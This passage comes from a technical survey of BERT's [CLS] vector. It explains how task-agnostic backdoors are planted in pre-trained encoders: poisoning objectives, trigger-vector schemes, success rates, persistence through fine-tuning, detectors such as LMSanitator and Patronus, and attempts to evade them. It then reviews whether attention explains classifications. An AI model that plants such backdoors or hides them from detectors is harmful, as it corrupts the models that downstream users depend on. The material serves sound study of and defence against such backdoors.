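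triggered text:  MSE(h_CLS, V) + Σ_{i ≠ CLS} MSE(h_i, r_i)
```

V is the predefined output representation, a vector that the attacker fixes in advance. The term with V pulls the [CLS] vector of every triggered text toward V. The loss on ordinary text is also necessary, because without it the model could output V for everything. The remaining sum keeps the word vectors of triggered texts close to normal. The objective uses no labels, so any large collection of text will do.

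Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, repeated attacks of this kind and measured the cosine similarity between output vectors in BERT:

| Pair of texts | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Two different texts without a trigger | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Two different texts with a trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| The same text with and without a trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |

Adding the trigger word to a text hardly changes its [CLS] vector in a clean encoder, but in a backdoored one it turns the vector almost at right angles to its original direction. Texts that had little in common then end up with nearly identical vectors.

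Shen and colleagues chose vectors made only of 1s and −1s, such as all 1s for one trigger and all −1s for another. The last hidden state cannot match both exactly if the learned scales in layer normalisation are positive, because layer normalisation shifts the coordinates to a mean of zero before scaling them. The pooler's tanh can come very close to both, so the "output representation" in their experiments is probably the [CLS] vector after the pooler rather than the last hidden state.

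### From a fixed vector to a fixed label

If fine-tuning leaves the backdoor intact, every triggered text gives the classification head the same input, V, and so gets the same label. This holds for any head that reads only the [CLS] vector, however many layers the head has. In practice the vectors are only close to V, but the label is still the same if V is far enough from the decision boundary.

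The attacker can't know in advance which label that will be. The head starts from random weights, and its final form depends on the data. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, found that one and the same trigger led to different labels when they fine-tuned with different random seeds. To improve the odds, an attacker can plant several triggers, each with its own vector, and opposite vectors are a good choice. Without a pooler, their margins between classes A and B are

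```
margin(V)  =  (w_A − w_B) · V + (b_A − b_B)
margin(−V) = −(w_A − w_B) · V + (b_A − b_B)
```

Whenever (w_A − w_B) · V is larger in size than the difference between the biases, the two margins have opposite signs, so V and −V get different labels. With more than two classes, and ignoring biases, the class that scores highest at V scores lowest at −V, so they can't share a label. A pooler doesn't change much, since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). But fine-tuning also moves the encoder's outputs, so the labels tend to differ but aren't guaranteed to.

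Shen and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the vectors. POR-1 cuts the vector into eight blocks and switches them from −1 to 1 one after another, which gives nine vectors. POR-2 cuts it into three blocks and uses every combination of signs, which gives eight vectors. The team repeated the poisoning and the fine-tuning ten times and measured the share of labels that at least one trigger reached.

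| Dataset | Labels | Coverage with POR-1 | Coverage with POR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 75% | 95% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 67.8% |

POR-2 probably does better because its eight vectors form four opposite pairs, while POR-1 contains only one such pair. Neighbouring vectors in POR-1 also differ in just an eighth of their coordinates, so the head will often give them the same label. On YouTube, eight triggers could reach at most eight of the nine labels. With 16 triggers, coverage under POR-2 rose to 82%. Coverage matters when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "not spam". An attacker who will accept any wrong answer needs only one trigger that produces a label other than the true one.

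In *UOR*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) learn the vectors during training. Their loss treats ordinary texts as one group and the texts with each trigger as further groups, then pulls the vectors within a group together and pushes the groups apart. They report better results than with hand-picked vectors. They also point out a problem with how earlier work measured success. Earlier work took the label assigned to the trigger alone as the trigger's target, but the vector for a text containing the trigger sometimes falls in a different region from the vector for the trigger alone.

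### How many insertions flip a decision?

Shen and colleagues measured a backdoor's strength by counting how many copies of a trigger they had to insert at random positions before the classifier switched to the trigger's label. They compared their backdoor with RIPPLES, using the same five triggers and, in most cases, 8,000 fine-tuning examples. The RIPPLES models had all learned their backdoor on SST-2.

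| Dataset | Average length | Insertions, Shen and colleagues | Insertions, RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twitter (abuse) | 37 | 1.14 | 6.27 |
| Offenseval (abuse) | 38 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Amazon (sentiment) | 99 | 1.30 | 2.35 |
| Jigsaw (abuse) | 104 | 1.54 | 2.33 |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 167 | 1.29 | 3.27 |
| IMDb (sentiment) | 299 | 1.53 | 4.03 |
| Enron (spam) | 327 | 5.02 | 9.30 |
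| Ling-Spam (spam) | 884 | 6.17 | 8.85 |

On SST-2, where the RIPPLES attacker knew the task, the two attacks do equally well. The gap elsewhere mostly shows that a backdoor tied to one task's labels works less well on other tasks.

The spam results stand out. Many Ling-Spam messages exceed BERT's 512-token limit, which may have cut off some of the inserted triggers. Length doesn't explain the Enron result, because Enron messages are about as long as IMDb reviews but needed more than three times as many insertions. Four years later, Zhao and colleagues also found Enron to be an exception. With POR-2, their attack succeeded on 91 to 100% of texts in eight of nine tasks but on only 35% in Enron, and neither team explains why Enron is harder to attack.

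The method also worked on five other models, including RoBERTa and DeBERTa. On Amazon reviews, the average trigger needed between 1.00 and 3.13 insertions.

NeuBA, a closely related attack that Zhang and colleagues published earlier in 2021, also binds triggers to predefined vectors. To preserve normal behaviour, it continues the original pre-training alongside the backdoor task, whereas Shen and colleagues copy the outputs of a frozen model. Zhang and colleagues report success rates near 100%. With BERT on SST-2, they made the classifier output "positive" 100.0% of the time and "negative" 93.0%, but these figures are the best results for each label across the fine-tuning seeds.

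Shen and colleagues instead averaged over all six NeuBA triggers and found success rates of 31 to 36% for three versions of the attack, compared with 78.3% for their own attack. In the version that the NeuBA team had uploaded to Hugging Face, one trigger worked 98.7% of the time and another 6.5%. Shen's team had an interest in showing that its own attack was better, but a retest by Zhao and colleagues also found NeuBA unreliable. They measured a success rate of 75.9% on SST-2 but only 11.2% on IMDb, where a classifier without a backdoor scored 9.3% through ordinary mistakes.

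### Where the backdoor sits in the encoder

To locate the backdoor, Shen and colleagues swapped the embedding layers of a clean and a backdoored BERT. On triggered texts, the clean embeddings with the backdoored encoder layers produced the same output as the fully backdoored model (cosine similarity 1.00). The backdoored embeddings with the clean encoder layers produced output with a similarity of −0.02 to the backdoored model's and 0.97 to the clean model's. The backdoor is therefore in the twelve encoder layers, and the embeddings hardly matter. RIPPLES, by contrast, overwrites the trigger's embedding, so comparing a suspect model's embeddings with the originals might reveal RIPPLES but would miss this attack.

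They then looked at attention in a short sentence about a film, with a nonsense word as the trigger. BERT splits that word into two pieces. [CLS] attended little to either piece in the clean model, but attended strongly to the first piece in layers 7 to 12 of the backdoored model.

[CLS] attended little to the trigger's second piece, yet inserting the first piece alone never activated the backdoor, however often it was repeated. The first piece attended to the second in the first three layers. So the encoder seems to detect the trigger at the first piece's position in the early layers, and [CLS] collects the result from there later. A phrase such as "not dull" can reach [CLS] by the same indirect route.

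Shen and colleagues show attention rising together with the attack, mainly in a single sentence, with similar maps in an appendix. They don't test whether the attack would fail if the attention were blocked, so this evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that manipulated attention is the leading cause of the attack's success. Attention also can't produce the attack alone. Even if a head gave the trigger all its attention, the head's output would be the trigger's value vector, so training must also have shaped the values, or the layers that follow, to push [CLS] towards V.

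### Mean pooling is vulnerable too

Shen and colleagues also trained a BERT in which two triggers moved the average of all token vectors to a predefined vector, then fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews. The triggers needed 1.29 and 1.00 insertions, about the same as in the [CLS] attack. In another model, one trigger targeted the average and the other targeted [CLS], and they needed 1.41 and 1.68 insertions respectively.

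An attacker can plant a backdoor in any output that a later classifier is likely to use, not just the [CLS] vector. In named-entity recognition, where the classifier labels every token separately, the same method reduced accuracy on names from 98.47% to 0% with one trigger and to 0.05% with another.

Mean pooling may still help against an attacker who prepared only for [CLS]. The objective for that attack holds the word vectors near their normal values. In a text of n tokens, the average would then move by only

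```
(V − r_CLS) / n
```

plus whatever the trigger adds as an ordinary word. With 100 tokens, this is 1% of the shift at [CLS]. That follows from the formula and is not a measured result, and it would be risky to rely on it, since a single model can carry both kinds of trigger.

### How much does fine-tuning erase?

Fine-tuning data normally contains no triggered texts, so fine-tuning can weaken the link between trigger and V only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one backdoored BERT on datasets of 1,000 to 512,000 Amazon reviews. With small datasets, the number of trigger insertions needed for the attack stayed roughly constant. It began to rise for most triggers at 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked.

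Repeating the same data had much less effect. Over 25 passes, the triggers weakened at first and then levelled off. If the team used its usual 8,000 examples, the model processed 200,000 examples, counting repeats, so the amount of training can't be the whole explanation. Shen and colleagues suggest that new examples keep changing the model, while repeated ones stop changing it once the classifier fits them.

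Most projects have fewer than half a million labelled examples, and most of the classification datasets that the team checked on Hugging Face contain fewer than 100,000. A higher learning rate also weakens the backdoor, as Zhang and colleagues found with NeuBA, but it can lower accuracy on ordinary texts. Wei and colleagues report that more data doesn't weaken the backdoor at all in prompt-tuning, where the user keeps the encoder frozen and trains only a small set of added parameters.

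### Finding and removing the backdoor

Backdoors in generative models have attracted growing attention, as *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) notes, but work on defending encoders has continued. Pruning, an older defense, removes neurons that are rarely active on clean text, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. When Zhang and colleagues followed pruning with further fine-tuning, NeuBA's success rate on SST-2 fell from 100.0% to 8.7% for one label and from 93.0% to 12.5% for the other, while accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

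Pruning worked much less well for Shen and colleagues, who had to remove 30% of the neurons before most of their triggers weakened. By then, accuracy on clean text had fallen from 98.35% to 89.45%. They don't mention any fine-tuning after the pruning, and if they did none, that may account for some of the loss.

More recent defences use the collapse of different texts onto one vector, which is what makes the attack work. Wei and colleagues search for that vector instead of the trigger. They insert artificial embeddings into ordinary sentences and adjust them by gradient descent until the output is far from normal and nearly the same for every sentence. Such embeddings exist for an encoder with a backdoor, and because they don't have to correspond to real words, they are easier to search for than a trigger in a vocabulary. Their tool, LMSanitator, correctly classified 92.8% of 960 models as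 clean or backdoored. It also found 11 of the 12 backdoors in two models that the NeuBA team had released.

LMSanitator can then monitor a running classifier. It compares the signs of the output vector's coordinates with those of each recovered vector and raises an alarm if at least 80% agree. If the signs of a normal 768-number vector were independent coin flips, about 384 would agree, with a standard deviation of 14, and the alarm level of 615 would be more than 16 standard deviations away. Real coordinates are correlated, so this overstates the safety margin, but Wei and colleagues report that false alarms are rare. After an alarm, LMSanitator deletes words in turn until the alarm stops.

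The team designed this monitoring for prompt-tuning, which suits it because a frozen encoder keeps producing the same vector. Zhao and colleagues object that ordinary fine-tuning changes the outputs, so vectors recovered beforehand may no longer match. Their method, Patronus, searches instead for the trigger words, which stay the same when the weights change. It uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to find words that make the outputs for different texts more similar. A candidate counts as a trigger if adding it to a text gives an output with a similarity below 0.4 to the original output, and the outputs for different texts containing it have a similarity above 0.9.

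Patronus missed one of 436 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 15 clean ones. It was less accurate at identifying the trigger words. It found nearly all single-token triggers but only 77 to 86% of those that BERT splits into several tokens, and just over half of the words it flagged were triggers.

Zhao's team proposes two ways to use the flagged words. Adversarial fine-tuning adds them to the labelled examples without changing the labels. Adversarial pre-training reverses the original attack by pulling the vector of each triggered text back to the vector of the same text without the trigger. The table gives the attack's success rate under POR-2, the scheme with opposite vectors. OLID is a dataset of offensive posts.

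| Defence | SST-2 | IMDb | OLID | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 91.4% |
| Re-initialising part of the model | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 77.6% |
| Attention and gradient scores | 90.5% | 59.0% | 100.0% | 95.4% |
| Pruning | 59.9% | 24.6% | 98.7% | 72.6% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 10.2% | 7.2% | 31.1% | 1.4% |
| Adversarial pre-training | 9.0% | 9.0% | 45.6% | 3.5% |
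| No backdoor in the model | 8.0% | 9.3% | 30.9% | 5.6% |

Adversarial fine-tuning lowers the attack's success rate to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. Adversarial pre-training does too, except on OLID, where a gap of about 15 points remains. But only adversarial pre-training seems to remove the backdoor from the encoder. In the team's plots, triggered texts still formed their own clusters after adversarial fine-tuning, although each cluster was now on the correct side of the decision boundary.

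The poor result for attention and gradient scores is surprising, because Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), who proposed this defence in *Unmasking Backdoors*, report large reductions in attack success. They proposed it after observing that the trigger dominates both signals in backdoored encoders. The result may be poor because the trigger keeps the output at V, so small changes to any embedding barely affect the output and the gradient is too weak to single out the trigger. Neither paper tests this explanation.

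Defenders can also use the encoder's internal features, as *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) proposes. If [CLS] starts attending to the trigger in layer 7, as in Shen's example, its vector should start to look abnormal several layers before the decision, and a monitor on the intermediate layers could detect this. TABDet, a detector in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), judges whole models instead of single texts and can learn from backdoored models built for different tasks.

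An attacker who knows about these defences could try to make the collapse less visible. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the attack's training. When the penalty kept triggered vectors close to normal ones, or spread them out, the attack mostly stopped working. This makes sense because the head gives all triggered texts one label only if their vectors leave their usual places and gather in one region. A third version, which made the vectors of different triggers more alike, remained effective, but Patronus still found most of its triggers. These tests used fixed words as triggers, and a vocabulary search has no single word to find if the trigger is a writing style or a sentence structure. The team argues that style triggers would be easy to notice because they rewrite so much of the text, but it did not test Patronus against such a backdoor.

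## Do attention weights from [CLS] explain a decision?

A [CLS] classifier bases its decision on one vector, and information about the words reaches that vector only through attention. The weights that [CLS] gives to other positions can therefore seem to explain the decision. If [CLS] gives "dull" 40% of its attention, for example, "dull" may seem to account for much of the decision. The model already computes these weights, and they are easy to display as shading over the text.

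### Averaging the last layer

Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, turned this idea into a method called CLS-A. It takes the attention weights from [CLS] in the last layer and averages them over the H heads:

```
score(j) = (1/H) Σ_h α_j^(h)
```

CLS-A was tested with human participants on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with six layers. Each participant saw 100 texts with some words shaded blue and pressed one of two keys to label each text, for instance as "positive" or "negative". The shading came from CLS-A, from random numbers, or from one of two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's scores on many altered copies of a text, and SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the score among the words. Good shading was expected to help people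 label the texts faster and more accurately.

| Task | CLS-A | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 10.52 s, 96.1% | 10.83 s, 96.4% | 10.74 s, 95.4% | 11.21 s, 95.2% |
| Film genre, experiment 2 | 9.13 s, 80.9% | 8.72 s, 79.1% | 8.74 s, 80.4% | 8.79 s, 79.9% |
| Film genre, experiment 3 | 10.85 s, 85.9% | 11.25 s, 84.9% | 11.66 s, 80.0% | 12.28 s, 83.0% |

People were 6% faster with CLS-A than with random shading on sentiment and 12% faster in experiment 3, and both differences were statistically significant. In experiment 2, they were slightly slower with CLS-A than with random shading, and no method differed significantly from random. Bhan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CLS-A helps on all three tasks. They give inconsistent participant numbers (50, 25 and 25 in one place, 100, 50 and 50 in another) and are inconsistent about which genre experiment used horror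 and comedy and which used action and drama. All the participants worked at the same data science consulting firm.

A bigger problem is that the experiment used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. Any shading that draws the eye to "dull" or "brilliant" should therefore help people find the right label, whether or not the classifier relied on those words. Shading words from a sentiment dictionary might do well in this test without any access to the model.

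Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, also ran experiments with people, but measured how much they trusted and relied on the model. Akula and Zhu considered only tasks where attention agrees well with gradient-based measures of importance, which should have favoured attention, and still concluded that attention doesn't work as an explanation.

### Attention rollout

CLS-A treats the last layer's weights as weights on words, although the vectors at those positions have already absorbed information from other words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Let W(ℓ) be the table of attention weights in layer ℓ, averaged over heads, with one row for each position that attends. Rollout mixes this table with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection,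 and multiplies the results:

```
A(ℓ) = 0.5 W(ℓ) + 0.5 I
R    = A(L) · A(L−1) · … · A(1)
```

The [CLS] row of R contains one score for each input token. Each score is the sum of the weights of all routes from that token to [CLS], and a route's weight is the product of the weights along it.

A two-layer model might receive three tokens, [CLS], "not" and "dull". In layer 1, "dull" attends mostly to "not". In layer 2, [CLS] attends mostly to "dull".

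| Row | to [CLS] | to "not" | to "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| W(1), from [CLS] | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| W(1), from "not" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| W(1), from "dull" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| W(2), from [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

After mixing with the identity matrix, the three rows of A(1) are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.4, 0.55), and the [CLS] row of A(2) is (0.6, 0.05, 0.35). The rollout score of "not" is then

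```
0.6 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.24
```

The same calculation gives 0.26 for "dull" and 0.50 for [CLS]. CLS-A would give "dull" seven times the score of "not", while rollout gives them almost equal scores because much of the information [CLS] takes from the "dull" position came from "not". The 0.50 for [CLS] explains nothing about this text, since the [CLS] embedding is the same for every input.

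Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each word to [CLS]. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, "not" and "dull" both get 0.5.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer encoder trained to predict from [CLS] whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Each word's importance was measured by replacing it with an "unknown" token and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation between these changes and raw attention from [CLS] in the last layer was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rollout reached 0.71 and attention flow 0.70. Raw attention in the first layer scored 0.69, which fits the explanation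 that mixing is the problem, because the first layer is the only one where [CLS] attends to words before information from other words has been mixed into them.

Rollout can't show which class a word supports. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to image classifiers, notes that the method estimates each input's contribution to [CLS] regardless of which class scores highest. In a review that calls the acting brilliant and the plot dull, "brilliant" and "dull" could both score highly, and the scores wouldn't show that they support opposite classes. Newer work also tends to make weaker claims about rollout. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, and cautions that it doesn't describe exactly how the hidden states evolve.

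### Learning what people would highlight

CLS-A and rollout combine attention weights by a fixed rule. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead trains a small network, ExpNet, to find a rule. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer: the attention from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the twelve heads. A hidden layer of 16 units turns them into a score between 0 and 1. ExpNet learns to predict whether a person would mark the word as a reason for the label.

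Mihaila used three tasks: sentiment (SST-2), grammatical acceptability (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. People marked the words in HateXplain and in the test sets of the other two tasks. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked the training examples for those two. The table shows F1 scores for agreement with the marked words.

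| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best of twelve other methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Raw last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 or 0.259 | 0.293 or 0.256 |

Mihaila gives two different values for random choice on each of CoLA and HateXplain. If the higher CoLA value is right, none of the twelve other methods beats random choice on CoLA.

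ExpNet's lead is also partly a result of how the test counted words. ExpNet marked every word that scored above 0.5, but each of the other methods had to mark a fixed number (3 on SST-2, 15 on CoLA and 9 on HateXplain). On CoLA, raw attention found every word the annotators had marked, but only 21% of the words it marked were right, as would happen if it highlighted nearly the whole sentence. On HateXplain, the published precision and recall imply that raw attention marked only half as many words as the annotators did. Results are closer on a measure that compares rankings without a cut-off. ExpNet still did best on SST-2, but some gradient-based methods were slightly ahead on the other two tasks.

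Mihaila also trained versions of ExpNet on half of the inputs. On HateXplain, the version that used only attention from the words to [CLS] best predicted what people would highlight, scoring 0.503, compared with 0.484 for attention from [CLS] to the words and 0.473 for both together. But in the last layer, attention from a word to [CLS] changes only that word's vector, which the classification head ignores, so these twelve weights can't affect the decision. They may be correlated with something the classifier uses, since the layer computes them from the same vectors. Still, an explanation can agree with people even when it is based only on weights that don't affect the decision.

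### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, call an explanation plausible if people agree with it and faithful if the model relied on the highlighted words. To test faithfulness, they delete words and run the classifier again. Let m(x) be the probability of the predicted class for text x, and let r be the highlighted words:

```
comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
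sufficiency       = m(x) − m(r alone)
```

If an explanation is faithful, deleting the words it highlights should lower the predicted probability a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should leave it nearly unchanged (low sufficiency). In an example with invented probabilities, a classifier gives "The film was not dull." a 90% probability of being positive, and three methods highlight different words.

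| Highlighted | Probability without these words | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only these words | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "dull" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| "dull" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| "film", "was" | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

Highlighting only "dull" would score best on comprehensiveness but poorly on sufficiency, since "dull" on its own points to the opposite class.

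DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, gradients, LIME and random scores on classifiers that put a recurrent network and a single attention layer on top of BERT. For methods that score every word, they deleted the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results. They measured agreement with people by the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better.

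| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: attention | gradients | LIME | random | Agreement with people: attention | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.417 | 0.280 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.235 | 0.291 |
| MultiRC (reading) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.244 | 0.208 |
| CoS-E (common sense) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.606 | 0.544 |
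| e-SNLI (entailment) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.395 | 0.513 |

On all five datasets, deleting the words that attention ranked highest had less effect than deleting those picked by gradients or LIME. On FEVER and MultiRC, it had barely more effect than deleting random words. Yet attention rankings matched human judgments better than LIME's did on three of the five datasets. The contrast is clearest on film reviews, where attention scored well above LIME on agreement with people but below it on comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of deleting the chosen words.

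Deletion tests also have a weakness, because deleting words can produce text unlike the complete reviews on which the classifier trained. In the example "The film was not.", the fall to 0.30 may be due more to the stray "not" than to the role of "dull" in the full sentence. Mihaila gives this as a reason to measure agreement with people instead, and adds that a model may have a second route to the same answer after a deletion. Comparing the results with random deletion helps somewhat, because random deletion also produces odd text, but different methods delete different words and so leave different kinds of odd text.

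*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how far the scores can be inflated. On a task about medical trials, adding an algorithm to the model raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score stayed at 58.2. The algorithm uses a detector to recognise the shortened texts that the test creates, so it can treat them differently without changing decisions on ordinary texts. A high comprehensiveness score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness if someone has optimised for it. This is less of a problem for the ERASER comparison, because all the methods explain the same ordinary model.

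### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument about attention began with recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. In the models that Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested, one attention layer averages the hidden states h_t and passes the result straight to the output. For two classes, the output depends on a single number:

```
θ · Σ_t α_t h_t = Σ_t α_t u_t,   where u_t = θ · h_t
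```

Any other set of weights that gives the same weighted sum of the u values gives the same prediction. If two words have u = 2 and a third has u = −1, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give 1.7, though a heat map would show them as quite different explanations. In their data, IMDb film reviews have 179 tokens on average, so the weights can be rearranged in many ways without changing the prediction.

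Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights and often found ones that were almost as different from the originals as possible but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", with the same prediction. They argue that if very different weights would have led to the same decision, we can't say the model made that decision because of its original weights. One exception was a task of detecting diabetes from medical records, where shifting attention did change the positive predictions, probably because a few words are decisive.

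They also compared attention with input gradients. The rank correlation on IMDb was only 0.37, but it rose to about 0.65 when the network processed each word separately instead of reading the text in sequence. So mixing between words before the attention layer is a likely cause of the poor match.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights show which of the attention layer's own inputs matter, whatever those inputs contain. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and checked whether the decision changed. On four datasets, it stayed the same for roughly 86 to 91% of texts, partly because long texts repeat their evidence. But they also removed inputs one after another until the decision flipped, and in 10 of 16 models, ranking the inputs by gradient took fewer removals than ranking them by attention for most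 texts. Ranking by attention still usually took fewer removals than a random order, so they call attention a noisy indicator of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlation results but reject their argument from alternative weights. They point out that a trained component computes the weights from the text, while Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text without showing that any model would produce them. They also argue that attention may provide *an* explanation, even if it is not the only one.

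To test whether trained weights carry real information, they gave them to a simpler network that processes each word on its own. On IMDb, this network had an F1 score of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, and 0.905 with those of the recurrent network. With weights from a model trained to attend elsewhere, it managed only 0.700. Trained attention therefore does identify useful words. But that other model made nearly the same predictions as the original, so Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative weights can come from a real model as well as from a search. (A later section covers attacks that train attention to mislead.)

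They conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations, so the two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that different attention can support the same predictions, but they dispute whether that disqualifies attention as an explanation. For someone who wants to know which words a decision depended on, the deletion results matter more than this dispute, and attention does worse than the alternatives in those results. In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone with this aim should prefer attention to methods designed to score input words. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes the debate as unlikely to end soon.

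### Why [CLS] attention is harder to interpret

None of these 2019 experiments used BERT's [CLS] vector. In the recurrent models, the weighted average goes straight to the output, so the weights at least describe the last step before the decision. In BERT, several other things come between the weights and the decision, and each is a reason to trust the weights less.

By the last layer, the vector at a position no longer represents a single word. Brunner and colleagues found that a token contributes about 11% of the vector at its own position there. A heat map of attention from [CLS] can therefore miss important words. Shen and colleagues' backdoor needed both pieces of its trigger, but [CLS] attended strongly only to the first. CLS-A would leave the second piece almost unshaded, while rollout is designed to trace indirect routes like the one that piece takes.

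The weights also leave out the value vectors. [CLS] receives α_j v_j from position j, so a large weight on a short vector adds little. If a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.6 and "dull" a weight of 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2, the contributions have lengths of 0.06 and 0.4. A heat map of the weights would rank [SEP] above "dull", even though "dull" contributes more. Heads that put most of their attention on [SEP] when the input contains nothing relevant to them may also add little to [CLS] for this reason. The next section covers methods that include the value vectors.

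Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* that weights can also matter because their pattern itself carries information to later layers. For example, a model could attend to a comma in one class of text and a full stop in another, so that the punctuation signals the label without being evidence for it.

The residual connection is another problem for CLS-A, because it carries forward whatever information [CLS] gathered in earlier layers. If [CLS] took in "not dull" in layer 8, its heads in layer 12 could attend to the full stop and [CLS] would still contain that information. Mohebbi and colleagues' probes suggest this is realistic, since they detected swapped words from [CLS] almost as well after layer 8 as after layer 12. Rollout accounts for the residual connection but always gives it a share of one half, regardless of the sizes of the two vectors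 that the layer adds.

For [CLS] too, other attention weights would give exactly the same head output in any text of more than 65 tokens. A BERT head outputs 64 numbers and the weights must add up to 1, so the weights have to satisfy only 65 equations. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here as well, since the model's queries and keys may never produce those other weights.

Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with input gradients on a sentiment classifier of this type, a DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2. Over 100 texts, the average rank correlation with the gradients was 0.09 for raw last-layer attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. On their small verb-number model, the correlations were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61. Gradients are an imperfect reference because they are reliable only for small changes. But with correlations this close to zero, attention and gradients rank the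 words of a review almost independently, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to what the classifier used.

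## Can the [CLS] vector be divided into the contributions of each word?

Attention weights leave out the value vectors, the residual connections and the classification head. A more complete explanation would follow each word through all of them to the decision. The aim is to write the [CLS] vector as a sum with one vector per input token, and then to pass each of those vectors through the head:

```
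h_CLS = Σ_k h_CLS←k
y_c   = Σ_k y_c←k
```

Here h_CLS←k is the part of the [CLS] vector that comes from token k, y_c is the logit of class c, and y_c←k is token k's contribution to that logit. The sign of the contribution shows whether the word supports the class or counts against it.

Take the toy classifier from the first section without its pooler. The margin for "positive" is three times the first number of the [CLS] vector minus twice the second. If the vector for "The film was not dull." is (0.3, 0.1), the margin is 0.7, and it might divide like this:

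| Source | Part of the vector | Length of the part | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.41 | +1.4 |
| "dull" | (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.22 | −0.8 |
| Everything else | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | +0.1 |
| Sum | (0.3, 0.1) | | +0.7 |

Requiring the contributions to add up to the vector is a weak condition, because giving every token an equal share would satisfy it without explaining anything. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) notes that a good division must also meet other criteria, such as a sensible relation between an input's score and its effect on the output. The methods below are attempts to divide the vector by following the encoder's computation.

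### Value norms

An attention head's output is a sum already, so it is the easiest place to start. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write it as

```
head output = Σ_j α_j f(x_j),   where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O
```

W_V and b_V produce the value vector, and W_O is the head's part of the matrix that combines the heads. The paper measures the contribution of position j by the length, or norm, of α_j f(x_j) instead of by α_j alone.

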